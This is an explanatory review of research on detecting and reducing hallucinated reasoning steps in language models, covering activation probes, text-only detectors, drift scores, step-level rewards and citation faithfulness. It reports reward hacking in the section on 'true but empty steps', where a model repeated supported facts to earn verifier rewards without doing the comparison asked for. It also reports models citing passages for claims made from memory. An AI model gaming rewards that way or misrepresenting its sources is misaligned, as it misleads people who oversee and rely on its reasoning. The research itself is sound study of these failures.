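The first part compares every token with its label and gives tokens inside entities ten times the weight of other tokens. The second part uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity, so it requires at least one high score in a hallucinated entity and low scores on every token in a supported one. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and increasingly from the highest-scoring token in each entity.

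The main comparison was with semantic entropy, which estimates how much a model's meaning varies when it answers repeatedly. For each entity, the researchers had the model write ten continuations from the point just before it. GPT-4.1 grouped the continuations that meant the same thing, and the researchers calculated

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of continuations in group c. Suppose the model continues "Most of those who left did so because of" with side effects six times, travel three times and work once. The entropy is then about 0.90. If it writes "side effects" all ten times, the entropy is 0, although passage B supports the reason no better than before. Semantic entropy therefore misses consistent inventions, and it also requires ten extra continuations for every entity.

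The results are in AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one. Suppose three hallucinated items score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two supported items score 0.4 and 0.1. The hallucinated item scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The table shows the AUC for Llama-3.3-70B. Adapters are small sets of extra weights inside the model that the researchers trained together with the probe.

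| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The mathematics result is surprising because the probes were trained only on entities. It suggests that they detect something broader than invented names. Probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind the others on long answers, no matter how many training examples they had.

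AUC does not show how a probe performs at any particular threshold. On the long factual answers, with each probe's threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the supported entities, the probe with adapters caught 72% of the hallucinated ones and the linear probe caught 65%.

Adapters can also change what the model writes. In a general test of answer quality, Llama-3.1-8B with adapters won only 36% of comparisons with the original model. When the researchers added a strong penalty for departing from the original's word probabilities, the adapted model won 53%, and the AUC on long answers was still 0.89. A linear probe avoids this problem because it only reads the activations.

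### How far to trust these scores

The labels used to train the probes contain many errors. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's label in 84% of cases. Obeso and colleagues also planted 904 errors in texts based on Wikipedia. Claude found 80.6% of them but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities left unchanged. A probe can learn Claude's mistakes, and repeating them may even raise its score on the long-answer tests, which use the same kind of labels.

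The probes transferred well between models. The researchers trained a probe with adapters on each of five models and tested it on answers from the other four. The AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own answers. A developer could therefore run a closed model's text through an open model and probe the open model, though this requires running a second model. However, every probe did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because that text contains correct facts that the smaller model has not learned and so cannot distinguish from fabrications. A small open model may therefore be poorly suited to monitoring a much stronger one.

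Obeso and colleagues also tested what happens when the system acts on the warnings. Llama-3.3-70B answered questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and the system replaced the answer with "I don't know" if any token scored above 0.5. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to nine, and correct answers fell from about 21 to ten. Sending flagged answers to a verifier would probably lose fewer correct answers than refusing outright.

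A more basic problem for source checking is that the labels depend on what Claude could find on the web. Given the document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, such a probe might flag the faithful answer, "Mars", and pass "Paris". Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly target contradictions of supplied material. It also has trouble with false relations between real things. In step 4 of the trial, for example, the error is an unsupported link between the withdrawals and side effects, with no invented name or number for the probe to find.

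### Probes trained on departures from a document

A probe can learn to detect unsupported text if its training labels come from comparing text with a source document. According to Obeso and colleagues, CH-Wang and colleagues trained such probes in 2024 to run while a model writes, on tasks such as summarisation. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. Its probe scores only finished responses, but it reads them together with the source.

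A second language model, the observer, processes the passages, the question and the response without generating any text. The method averages the observer's activations over the response tokens, compresses the average to 512 numbers and applies a linear probe. It leaves out the activations of the passage tokens, since those are the same whether or not the response is faithful. The passages still affect the score because they come before the response in the observer's input.

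The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth and tested it on 2,700 more.

| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 0.66 |
| Asking the observer whether anything is unsupported | 0.42–0.73 |
| LettuceDetect-large, which marks unsupported words | 0.86 |
| Probe on the observer's activations | 0.88–0.89 |
| Probe combined with LettuceDetect-large | 0.92 |

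The ranges cover four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each, the probe scored at least 0.17 higher than a direct question to the same model. Obeso and colleagues saw a similar gap. When they asked models whether sentences from the models' own long answers contained hallucinations, the AUC was only 0.58 to 0.68. A model's activations can evidently contain information that is missing from its yes-or-no answer, at least in models of this size that answer without reasoning first.

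The probe was better at ranking responses than at deciding which ones to flag. At a threshold of 0.5, its F1, which combines precision and recall, was at most 0.76, compared with 0.79 for LettuceDetect-large. The probe's F1 fell to about 0.40 for the two writers that hallucinated in only about 10% of their responses. Anyone using it on a stronger writer would have to choose a new threshold.

These results conflict with an earlier independent test. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods, and on RAGTruth every one had an AUC between 0.43 and 0.57, no better than guessing. The most likely explanation is the small amount of training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth responses, 400 for training and 100 for testing, and one of their probes had 49,164 inputs. With so many inputs and so few examples, a probe can memorise the training set. Even with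 15,090 examples, Rathmayr and colleagues found that a probe without compression did much better on its training data than on new responses. A probe trained on a few hundred of a company's own documents would probably have the same problem.

Nobody has shown that the observer method works sentence by sentence. RAGTruth marks the exact unsupported words, so researchers could test this by relabeling it by sentence. Even if the method works, the probe would give only a score, while a verifier can also point to the passage that contradicts a step. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compared several families of detectors and found that checks against evidence became highly competitive once reference text was available. When the documents are available, a probe is therefore more useful for choosing which steps to verify than for replacing the verifier.

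### Following a reasoning trace

Lu and colleagues designed their probes for reasoning traces and gave each step two scores. The step score estimates whether the current sentence introduces an error, and the prefix score estimates whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong. Suppose the model wrongly writes "Twenty-one withdrew" in step 2, then "So 210 remained" in step 3. The subtraction is correct, so step 3 should have a low step score, but the prefix score should stay high until the model corrects the number from step 2.

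To compute the step score, the probe takes a weighted average of the activations in the current sentence. The last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first because it follows the whole sentence. Averaging over the entire trace would hide new errors, since in a trace of 30 equally long sentences, the newest would contribute only a thirtieth of the result. Using the current sentence alone raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.06, to between 0.87 and 0.93 for the three models tested.

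The prefix probe reads the same average along with the step score. If the prefix score is lower than the step score, training adds a penalty:

penalty = (step score − prefix score)² × (step score)²

The penalty is about 0.20 when the step score is 0.9 and the prefix score is 0.4, but less than 0.004 when they are 0.3 and 0.1. A strong alarm therefore raises the prefix score, while a weak one has little effect. The prefix score can fall again if the model corrects itself, but in the published examples it rose quickly and fell only after several sound steps. A system may keep getting warnings for a while after it repairs a sentence.

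The data contain over 200,000 steps labelled by Claude 4.5. Claude was told whether each final answer was right and, when one was wrong, had to find the point where the reasoning went wrong. The researchers discarded traces with seriously inconsistent labels, and people agreed with more than 96% of the labels in a sample of the rest. This procedure makes the labels orderly, but it ties them to the correctness of the final answer. If a trace reached the right answer through an unsupported step, its last prefix would still have to be labelled clean.

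Lu and colleagues say that the method correctly classifies 78% of traces as right or wrong as the reasoning unfolds. That figure matches the accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B at the last step, when the reasoning is finished and can't be stopped early. About 73% of that model's traces ended in a wrong answer, so always guessing "wrong" would be about 73% accurate. The table compares the prefix score with always guessing the more common outcome, assuming that the test traces have the same mix of right and wrong answers as the whole dataset.

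| Model | Always guessing the same outcome | Prefix score at the last step | AUC at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.5% | 78.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6% | 76.1% | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 51.7% | 87.5% | 0.92 |

The gain is small for Llama but large for the DeepSeek model, the only one of the three trained on the outputs of a reasoning model. This result is encouraging for use on current systems, though it comes from a single model with 8 billion parameters.

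A bigger problem is that the step probe misses most early errors. In the first third of Llama's traces, it caught only 31% to 34% of the faulty steps, compared with more than 80% in the last third. Detection is therefore weakest when stopping would save the most, before the model has built on the error. Throughout the trace, about three-quarters of the steps the probe flagged were faulty, so its early flags were about as reliable as its later ones.

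The threshold, which was 0.5 throughout, seems to be part of the cause. The AUC was higher in the first third than in the last (0.89 compared with 0.82), so the probe ranked early steps well but gave most of the faulty ones scores below 0.5. Early errors were also rarer. A lower threshold for early steps should catch more errors but would also flag more sound steps. Alternatively, a builder could run the verifier on every early step, when the model is taking facts from the passages, and use the probe to select later steps for checking.

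### A detector that reads only the text

Probes need access to a model's activations, which closed models do not give. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, instead trained separate small models to read a question and its answer and score every token of the answer. These detectors, called TokenHD, range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They do not use sources or require the answer to be split into steps.

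The researchers trained the detectors on about 49,000 solutions to mathematics problems, nearly all containing errors. Four models marked the mistakes, and the researchers gave more weight to those that agreed best with stronger labellers. GPT-5 and o3 supplied the correct labels for the test. The largest detector had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.90 on four sets of problems. This score covers only answers that contained errors, so it measures how well the detector finds the mistake in a bad answer and is weak evidence of how well it separates bad answers from good ones. In a separate test on good answers, the detector left 98.7% of tokens unflagged on one problem set.

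At a fixed threshold, results depended heavily on the text's author and subject. The scores below are F1 for marking the erroneous tokens in faulty answers. The "mixed" detector was also trained on code and on answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Text | Trained on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics by GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Mathematics by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.4 | 42.5 |
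| Code by GPT-4o-mini | 49.4 | 73.6 |
| Code by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.4 | 68.2 |

More varied training solved most of the problem with code but hardly helped with Gemini's mathematics. The detector transferred well to text from two other models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, so a builder cannot assume that it will work or that it will fail on a new model's text.

Min and colleagues designed TokenHD mainly for finished answers, and its training suits it to errors that a reader can find from the question alone. It might catch an arithmetic error such as 231 − 11 = 210. It cannot detect that passage B gives eleven instead of twenty-one unless someone includes the passage with the question, and the researchers did not train it for that.

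### What "semantic drift" scores measure

Several papers describe hallucination as semantic drift, but they measure different things. The plainest meaning is that a text starts out accurate and becomes less so. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, measured this in 500 biographies that Llama 2 70B wrote from memory. A fact-checking system labelled each fact as supported or unsupported. For every place where the text could be split, the researchers averaged two shares:

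½ × (share of facts before the split that are supported + share of facts after it that are unsupported)

The drift score is the highest value over all splits, and the drift point is the split that produces it. If seven of the first eight facts are supported and seven of the remaining nine are not, the split after the eighth fact scores (7/8 + 7/9)/2, or about 0.83.

The average score was 0.78, and GPT-4 also scored 0.78. Spataru and colleagues say that a text with no clear separation should score around 0.5, but choosing the best split raises the score. Ten facts that alternate between right and wrong also score 0.78 if the split can come after the first fact. To reduce this problem, the researchers tested a minimum number of facts on each side, but the scores changed only slightly. When they compared the real order of the facts with random orders, more than 40% of the biographies showed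 significant drift, so the pattern is real but less widespread than the average score suggests.

In 37% of the biographies, the drift point fell within the first 10% of the facts. To stop there, a system needs a signal that works almost from the start. The model's own token probabilities had little correlation with accuracy. Comparing each sentence with other biographies sampled from the same model worked better, with a correlation of −0.41. The table shows the results of stopping.

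| When the text stops | Facts per biography | Supported | Correct facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the normal length | 43.9 | 44.6% | 100% |
| At the true drift point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 41.8% |
| When ending is among the five likeliest next tokens | 14.5 | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| When disagreement with other samples rises | 17.7 | 64.8% | 58.4% |

Stopping at the true drift point requires already having the labels. The best practical rule in the table lost about 42% of the correct facts and took roughly nine times as much computation as writing the whole biography once. These models wrote without documents, so text based on supplied passages may not drift in the same way. The drift score also needs a label for every fact, so it can be used to study finished text but not to detect drift during writing.

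Another group of methods uses "drift" to mean changes between layers while the model processes the same text. *The Geometry of Truth* (Mir, 2025) compares the activations at each layer with a "ground-truth" vector and treats movement away from that vector as a sign of hallucination. It makes the strongest claims for this approach, reporting an AUC of 0.96.

However, the paper defines the ground-truth vector as the output of a separate sentence encoder run on the statement itself, so the vector represents what the statement says, whether or not it is true. Information about truth comes from the training labels. Training pulls the two vectors together for statements labelled true and pushes them apart for those labelled false. The resulting separation shows that a trained classifier can tell the two groups apart, but not that false statements naturally drift from the truth inside the model.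 The average movement between layers was 0.263 for both groups.

The evidence is also narrow. The tests used GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, and about 1,000 statements from TruthfulQA and artificial pairs, such as water boiling at 100°C or 150°C. The paper reports a balanced accuracy of about 0.73 in training but does not explain the gap between this and the AUC of 0.96. One graph shows true statements settling at an alignment of about −0.15 and false ones at about −0.20, while a table gives 0.86 and −0.29. Mir says the method works on larger models and unfamiliar subjects but gives no detailed results for either.

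Hussain and Kantarcioglu give another reason to be cautious about such tests. In four of their six datasets, including TruthfulQA, the prompt contained both the correct and the false answer. A simple comparison of the words in the two answers, without a model, reached an AUC of 0.69 on TruthfulQA and 0.98 on HaluEval, so a probe can score well on such data by picking up differences in wording.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu then tested drift between layers on HaluBench, where the prompt does not contain the answer. HalluShift, which measures the change in direction between two layers without labels, performed about as well as guessing. Their own probe learned from labelled examples which changes between layers mattered, and reached an AUC of 0.91. But SAPLMA, a 2023 probe that reads a single layer, did just as well. On this evidence, the labelled examples matter much more than measuring drift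 between layers.

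## Training the model to keep its reasoning supported

Verifiers and probes deal with steps the model has already written. Training can make the model less likely to write unsupported steps. However, reasoning models are usually trained by rewarding only the final answer, which can be right even when a step leading to it is unsupported.

### How a right answer reinforces an unsupported step

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more probable. The methods in this section mostly build on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

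advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

With an answer-only reward, an attempt earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every token in the attempt then gets the same advantage. Training raises the probability of all those tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

Suppose the model tries eight times to work out how many participants remained in the trial, and two attempts reach the right answer, 220. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7. If one of them contains step 4, training reinforces the unsupported "because of side effects" as strongly as the subtraction. On an easier question, where six of the eight attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of only about 0.6, so training reinforces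 unsupported steps in right attempts more strongly on hard questions.

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, measured how much unsupported reasoning there is for training to reinforce. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, questions about news articles from the NewsQA dataset. A judge model rated 67.4% of the answers as supported by the article, but only 6% of the reasoning traces as supported in every sentence.

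Many of the unsupported sentences may not have affected the answer. To find the sentences that did, the researchers removed sentences one at a time and identified the one whose removal made the answer least probable. They then used the same method to find the sentence that most affected that one, and so on back to the article. This chain was fully supported in 39.1% of traces, still far below the figure for answers.

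Nie and colleagues also argue that unsupported steps do harm even when the answer is right. They had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unsupported sentences, and the small model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of them. However, they told GPT-5.2 to add distractors, and from every five questions they kept the one that caused the most errors. They did not build similar questions around supported sentences, so it is unclear how much of the failure rate comes from the original unsupported step.

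### False statements that stay in the model

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) provides better evidence of lasting harm. The researchers trained six open models on knowledge questions with a reward based only on the answer. They extracted false statements from traces that reached the right answer and made each one an option in a four-choice question. They then tested how often the model chose the false statement at different points in training.

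After the model trained on a trace, it chose the false statement from that trace 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements from questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points. The effect was strongest on questions with few correct attempts, as expected from the GRPO formula.

The models memorised retracted statements almost as strongly as the rest. In the paper's illustration, a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself and gives the right answer. The reward covers the whole trace, so it reinforces the false sentence too. A second training pass through the data did not make the models forget. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model lowered the memorisation score by only about half a point. When "None of the above" replaced one of the wrong options, the models chose it 7.2 points less often after training on the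 false statement than before.

These models answered from memory, so the experiment tested whether their answers were factual, not whether a source supported them. Choosing a statement from a list is also easier than producing it unprompted, although the models also became more likely to write the false statements. The finding still matters for source checking because a model that has learned an invented fact may use it to fill a gap in the documents.

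Atmakuru and Goyal point out that penalising every false sentence, the obvious remedy, could discourage a model from trying an idea and then rejecting it, which is useful in mathematics and programming. They did not test any remedy.

Another option is to leave the false text in the trace but exclude it from what the model learns to write. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) did this with false answers during supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. In their examples, a model answers a question, asks itself a related question, answers the original again, and abstains if its two answers disagree.

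Leaving out the false text reduced unnecessary abstentions in seven of eight models, compared with training on the full examples. For Gemma-2-9B, they fell from 8.0% to 4.8% of questions, but wrong answers rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. Wrong answers also rose in four of the other models. The change clearly made most of the models more willing to answer, but it is much less clear whether it stopped them from learning falsehoods.

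### Scoring each sentence and restarting the trace

A step-level reward gives each sentence its own score. Two methods from February 2026, both named FaithRL, do this in different ways. In the version by Nie and colleagues, the small classifier HHEM labels each sentence of the trace as supported or unsupported by the documents. If the final answer is right, supported sentences get +1 and unsupported ones get −1, before any penalties. If the final answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1.

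For the trial, steps 1 to 3 would get +1 and step 4 would get −1, provided HHEM classifies the subtraction as supported. If the model wrote 210 instead of 220, steps 1 and 2 would also get −1, even though they are correct.

The method also cuts the trace at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from the sentence before it. The original and restarted traces then have the same beginning, so any difference in reward must come from what follows. If the original trace earns R and the restarted one earns R′, the effect is roughly

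shared beginning: (R + R′)/2
original ending: −(R′ − R)/2
new ending: +(R′ − R)/2

With R = 0.2 and R′ = 1, the beginning gets 0.6, the old ending −0.4 and the new ending +0.4. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the restarted trace scored higher than the original 83% of the time, but 61% of restarted traces still contained hallucinations, compared with 88% of the originals.

The table shows averages over five sets of questions. The first number in each cell is the percentage of answers that the judge considered supported, and the second is word overlap with the correct answer.

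| Model | Untrained | Answer-only reward | Step rewards and restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-trained, 1.5 billion | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

The traces improved too. In NewsQA traces with correct answers, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the DeepSeek-trained model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B.

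For the DeepSeek-trained model, the answer-only reward produced most of the gain in supported answers, though it made the traces on NewsQA less faithful as training went on. For Qwen3-1.7B, the same reward reduced supported answers by more than eight points. That drop may be due to the 2,048-token limit during training rather than to rewarding only the answer. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 1,805 tokens per attempt under that reward, so many attempts must have come close to the limit, and some probably ran out of room before giving an answer. The DeepSeek-trained model averaged 1,027 tokens, and its support did not fall.

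The restarts seem to matter more than the sentence scores. Without restarts, the DeepSeek-trained model gave supported answers 67.2% of the time, only a percentage point better than with no training and ten points worse than with the answer-only reward. Nobody tested restarts without sentence scores, so the scores may have added little.

The choice of verifier also matters. When the researchers replaced HHEM with Qwen3-8B, a much larger general model, Qwen3-0.6B ended at 76.1% and Qwen3-1.7B at 83.4%, both below their scores before training. HHEM also makes mistakes, with 83% recall and 86% precision on 200 responses checked by human annotators. Builders who plan to train against a verifier should therefore compare several on a small model first.

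### True but empty steps

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. A verifier approves any sentence that the documents support, so a model can collect rewards by restating the documents.

Nie and colleagues give an example from their own training in which the model was asked whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. The model wrote a very long trace that kept repeating who directed which film and adding that this "aligns with" the information provided. It mentioned both birth dates but never compared them.

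They added two penalties to prevent this. For each supported sentence, a program finds the most similar earlier sentence in the trace. If the similarity is above 0.9, the new sentence loses 0.2 for each time the trace has restated that earlier sentence. The first restatement therefore earns 0.8 instead of 1, and the fifth earns nothing. The second penalty applies when the trace repeats too many word sequences.

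An earlier version of the first penalty counted every similar previous sentence, which punished long traces too heavily because a useful step may resemble several others. Removing the final version of this penalty lowered the DeepSeek-trained model's share of supported answers from 79.8% to 77.9%, while removing the penalty for repeated words lowered it to 74.1%.

Neither penalty applies to a new sentence that is supported but irrelevant. If passage A also said that the trial opened in March, the model could earn the full reward for repeating that. Step rewards may even favour such sentences over useful ones, because small classifiers sometimes reject valid inferences. Copying a fact from passage A is therefore a safer way to earn a reward than calculating that 220 people remained.

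### Rewarding only the steps that the answer needs

The other *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with irrelevant sentences by using a stricter test for each step. It gives each training question an evidence set, the smallest set of facts needed to answer it. For a question about when the writer of "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died, the set contains the facts that Freddie Mercury wrote the song and that he died in 1991. A step passes only if every fact it relies on is in the set. In the trial, a step about the enrolment figures would pass, but one about the opening month would fail.

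The evidence sets come from the dataset's annotations, and a company's own documents will not have these. A builder would have to write the evidence sets or have a model write them, and any fact missing from a set would make good steps fail.

Gui and colleagues use the result to decide which parts of an attempt the model learns from. With their best setting, the rules are:

| Step | Attempt better than the group average | Attempt worse than the group average |
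|---|---|---|
| Stays within the evidence set | Reinforced | Left alone |
| Goes outside it | Left alone | Penalised |

If an attempt ends with 210, training does not give the correct steps 1 and 2 the penalty that Nie and colleagues would. If it ends with 220, training does not reinforce the side effects in step 4, and discourages them only if they also appear in a worse attempt. This rule seems well suited to preventing the memorisation that Atmakuru and Goyal found, although nobody has tested it for that purpose.

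The reward for the answer is also unusual. Let x be the share of questions that the model answers correctly before training, and y the share to which it gives a hallucinated answer. A correct answer then earns +y, abstaining from an answerable question earns 0, and a hallucinated answer earns −x. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p × y − (1 − p) × x

which is above zero only if p > x/(x + y). For x = 0.6 and y = 0.3, the threshold is 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. A model that is 60% sure loses 0.06 on average by answering, while one that is 75% sure gains 0.075. Under an ordinary answer-only reward, a wrong answer costs no more than abstaining, so guessing always pays.

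Declining to answer also earns a reward of +y if the documents do not contain the answer. This raises the confidence threshold for answering when the answer may be missing. If there is a 20% chance that the documents lack the answer, abstaining has an expected reward of 0.06, and answering has a higher expected reward only if the probability of being correct is above 73%.

The confidence thresholds for answering also depend on how well the model performs before training. Based on the untrained models' scores on MuSiQue, the training dataset, the threshold for an answerable question would be about 62% for Llama-3.1-8B and 78% for Qwen2.5-7B, the better of the two models.

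Gui and colleagues tested the method on three sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents. Some questions were unanswerable, usually because the researchers had removed a necessary document. The method's rate of hallucinated answers was 4.7 percentage points lower, and its rate of correct responses 1.6 points higher, than the average of GRPO and TruthRL, two methods that reward only outcomes. TruthRL, which also gives a wrong answer a lower reward than abstaining, was the stronger of the two. Compared with TruthRL alone, the method reduced hallucinated answers by 3.3 points for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen.

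"Correct" here includes declining to answer an unanswerable question. Separating the two kinds of question and averaging over the three sets gives a different picture:

| Model and training | Answerable, right | Answerable, hallucinated | Unanswerable, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 80.2% | 13.3% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Gui and colleagues | 77.0% | 11.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 78.2% | 16.2% | 87.5% |
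| Qwen2.5-7B, Gui and colleagues | 70.7% | 8.7% | 94.1% |

Both models answered fewer answerable questions correctly than they did after GRPO. Qwen lost about one right answer for every hallucination it avoided. That is a good trade-off for a legal or medical tool, but it mostly reflects more caution rather than better reasoning.

Most of the reduction in hallucination came from changing the answer reward. For Qwen, GRPO gave 82.8% correct responses and 14.4% hallucinated ones. Changing only the answer reward cut hallucinated responses to 8.8% but lowered correct responses to 79.8%. Adding the step rules cut hallucinated responses further, to 7.3%, and raised correct responses to 82.4%. The step rules alone gave 77.8% correct responses, fewer than GRPO, and 12.0% hallucinated ones.

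Gui and colleagues also tested FSPO, an earlier method by Li and Ng that rewards factually correct steps. Qwen did slightly worse after FSPO training, going from 67.8% correct and 16.2% hallucinated to 66.0% and 18.3%, which suggests that scoring every step does not help by itself.

The step rules may have had more effect on the reasoning traces. During training, the share of Qwen's steps that stayed within the evidence rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while GRPO and TruthRL produced no meaningful improvement. This advantage matters more if people will read the reasoning than if they see only the answer.

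### Does sticking to the evidence prevent wrong answers?

The theory behind this method assumes that a trace confined to the evidence set never ends in a hallucinated answer. Gui and colleagues checked this on 39,876 MuSiQue questions. Among traces that passed a strict faithfulness check, 89.5% avoided a hallucinated answer before training and 96.1% did after training.

These figures are less impressive beside the rates for all traces. On the MuSiQue test questions, the untrained model hallucinated 16.3% of its answers across all traces and 10.5% in traces that stuck to the evidence. After training, the rates were 5.9% and 3.9%. Sticking to the evidence therefore seems to remove about a third of the hallucinated answers. A model can still make mistakes when combining the right facts, for example by subtracting incorrectly.

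Among traces that used all the necessary evidence, 72.9% reached the right answer before training and 91.2% did after.

The number of traces that passed the strict check fell from 14,355 before training to 10,208 after it, even though the share of faithful steps rose sharply during training. This result is hard to explain, but the checks may have used different standards.

### One score for the whole trace

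A less resource-intensive approach is to check several properties of the trace and combine them into one reward. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CRAFT. The model writes a plan, lists the passages it will use, reasons from them and answers. Simple rules reward the correct format, the right passages and an exact answer.

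A judge model then checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, whether it cites only the listed passages, whether the answer follows from the reasoning, and whether the cited passages support the claims. The judge's part of the reward is the average of these four yes-or-no results.

A trace containing step 4 should fail only the last check, so the judge would still give it 0.75 out of 1. A trace with ten invented claims would get the same score if it passed the other checks. Training also applies the result to every token, so an unsupported step lowers the reward for the supported ones. Unlike either version of FaithRL, CRAFT does not show the model which sentence was unsupported.

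The results are still good. In the table, "accuracy" is the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference, and "faithful" is the percentage of traces that the judge found consistent overall.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Faithful before | Faithful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 35.8% | 53.1% | 58.5% | 83.9% |
| HotpotQA | 56.5% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 96.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 57.9% | 78.2% | 76.9% | 96.8% |

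Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters also improved, but the 0.5-billion-parameter model became less accurate on all three datasets. It got at most 6% of answers right before training, so it had few good attempts to learn from. The comparison with untrained models cannot show how much the judge's checks contributed, because the rewards for answers and passages changed at the same time.

TRACE, the method that lists its passages before reasoning, does not use a judge to compute its reward. Ren and colleagues give 1 point each for the correct format, the right answer and exactly the right list of passages. A partly right list gets half a point. A response that gets all three right receives a bonus of 10, for a total of 13 points, while one that is perfect except for a single unneeded passage gets 2.5. Without the bonus, the scores would be 3 and 2.5.

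As described earlier, the passage lists became almost useless when the researchers removed the bonus. The training was probably unstable, though Ren and colleagues attribute the result to the model taking shortcuts. A model that had found a shortcut should have earned more of the reward it was training for. Instead, the sum of the average scores for format, answer and passages on the test questions fell by about a third, from 2.44 early in training to 1.60 at the end.

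Ren and colleagues found one source of instability. Like many such methods, TRACE penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Let r be the original model's probability for a token divided by the current model's. The usual penalty formula changes the model in proportion to r − 1, while theirs uses ln r. When r is 1,000, the usual formula gives 999 and theirs gives about 7. In their tests, the usual formula produced spikes of up to 4.3 million, while theirs remained smooth.

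### Who judged the results

In most of these experiments, the system that measured the improvement was also part of the training.

| Method | Largest model trained | Judge of support in training | Judge of support in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 1.7 billion parameters | HHEM | Qwen3-32B |
| Gui and colleagues | 8 billion | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
| CRAFT | 7 billion | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
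| TRACE | 8 billion | The dataset's list of passages | The same list |

If a judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of sentence, a model trained against it can learn to write more sentences of that kind, and the same judge will score this as an improvement. This could inflate both the rise in faithful steps reported by Gui and colleagues and CRAFT's faithfulness scores. Their accuracy figures are less vulnerable, particularly CRAFT's, which come from exact matches. Nie and colleagues used a different judge for their results, which makes their lower rate of unsupported sentences more convincing, though that judge was also a model. TRACE's list isn't subject to a judge's errors, but it only shows whether the model picked the right passages.

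All four methods also used small models by the standards of late 2026, and the benefit may shrink as models improve. In tests by Nie and colleagues, the share of supported answers rose by 13.6 points for the model that started at 66.2% but by only 1.3 points for the one that started at 90.1%. There is less sign that the memorisation problem will shrink. Atmakuru and Goyal found it in models with up to 30 billion parameters, where recall of the false statements rose by about four points, similar to the rise in a model with 4 billion.

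## Testing whether the cited passage shaped the reasoning

Suppose the model learned from its training data that 231 people enrolled in the trial. It could write step 1 from memory and then cite passage A, whose figures add up to 231. The step would be true and the citation correct, but the model would not have used passage A to produce the number. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

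They define a citation as faithful if the document was among those supplied, supports the claim and had a causal effect on it. A verifier can test the first two conditions but not the third, because it checks only the passage and the finished step, which look the same whether the model took the claim from the passage or remembered it. The presence of a citation doesn't show which happened either. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found in *Cited but Unused* that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters attached citations to 89–100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as to claims they took from the passages.

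This may do little harm as long as the passage is right and nobody changes it. But if the researchers correct passage A to 37 women, the total becomes 241, and a model that relies on memory will still write 231. A verifier with the corrected passage should reject that number. But if the search also returns the old version, the model can cite that instead, and a verifier that reads only the cited passage will accept the step. So passing a support check on the current documents doesn't show that the model will follow them after they change.

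### Four tests

To find out whether a passage or a step had an effect, someone has to change it and run the model again.

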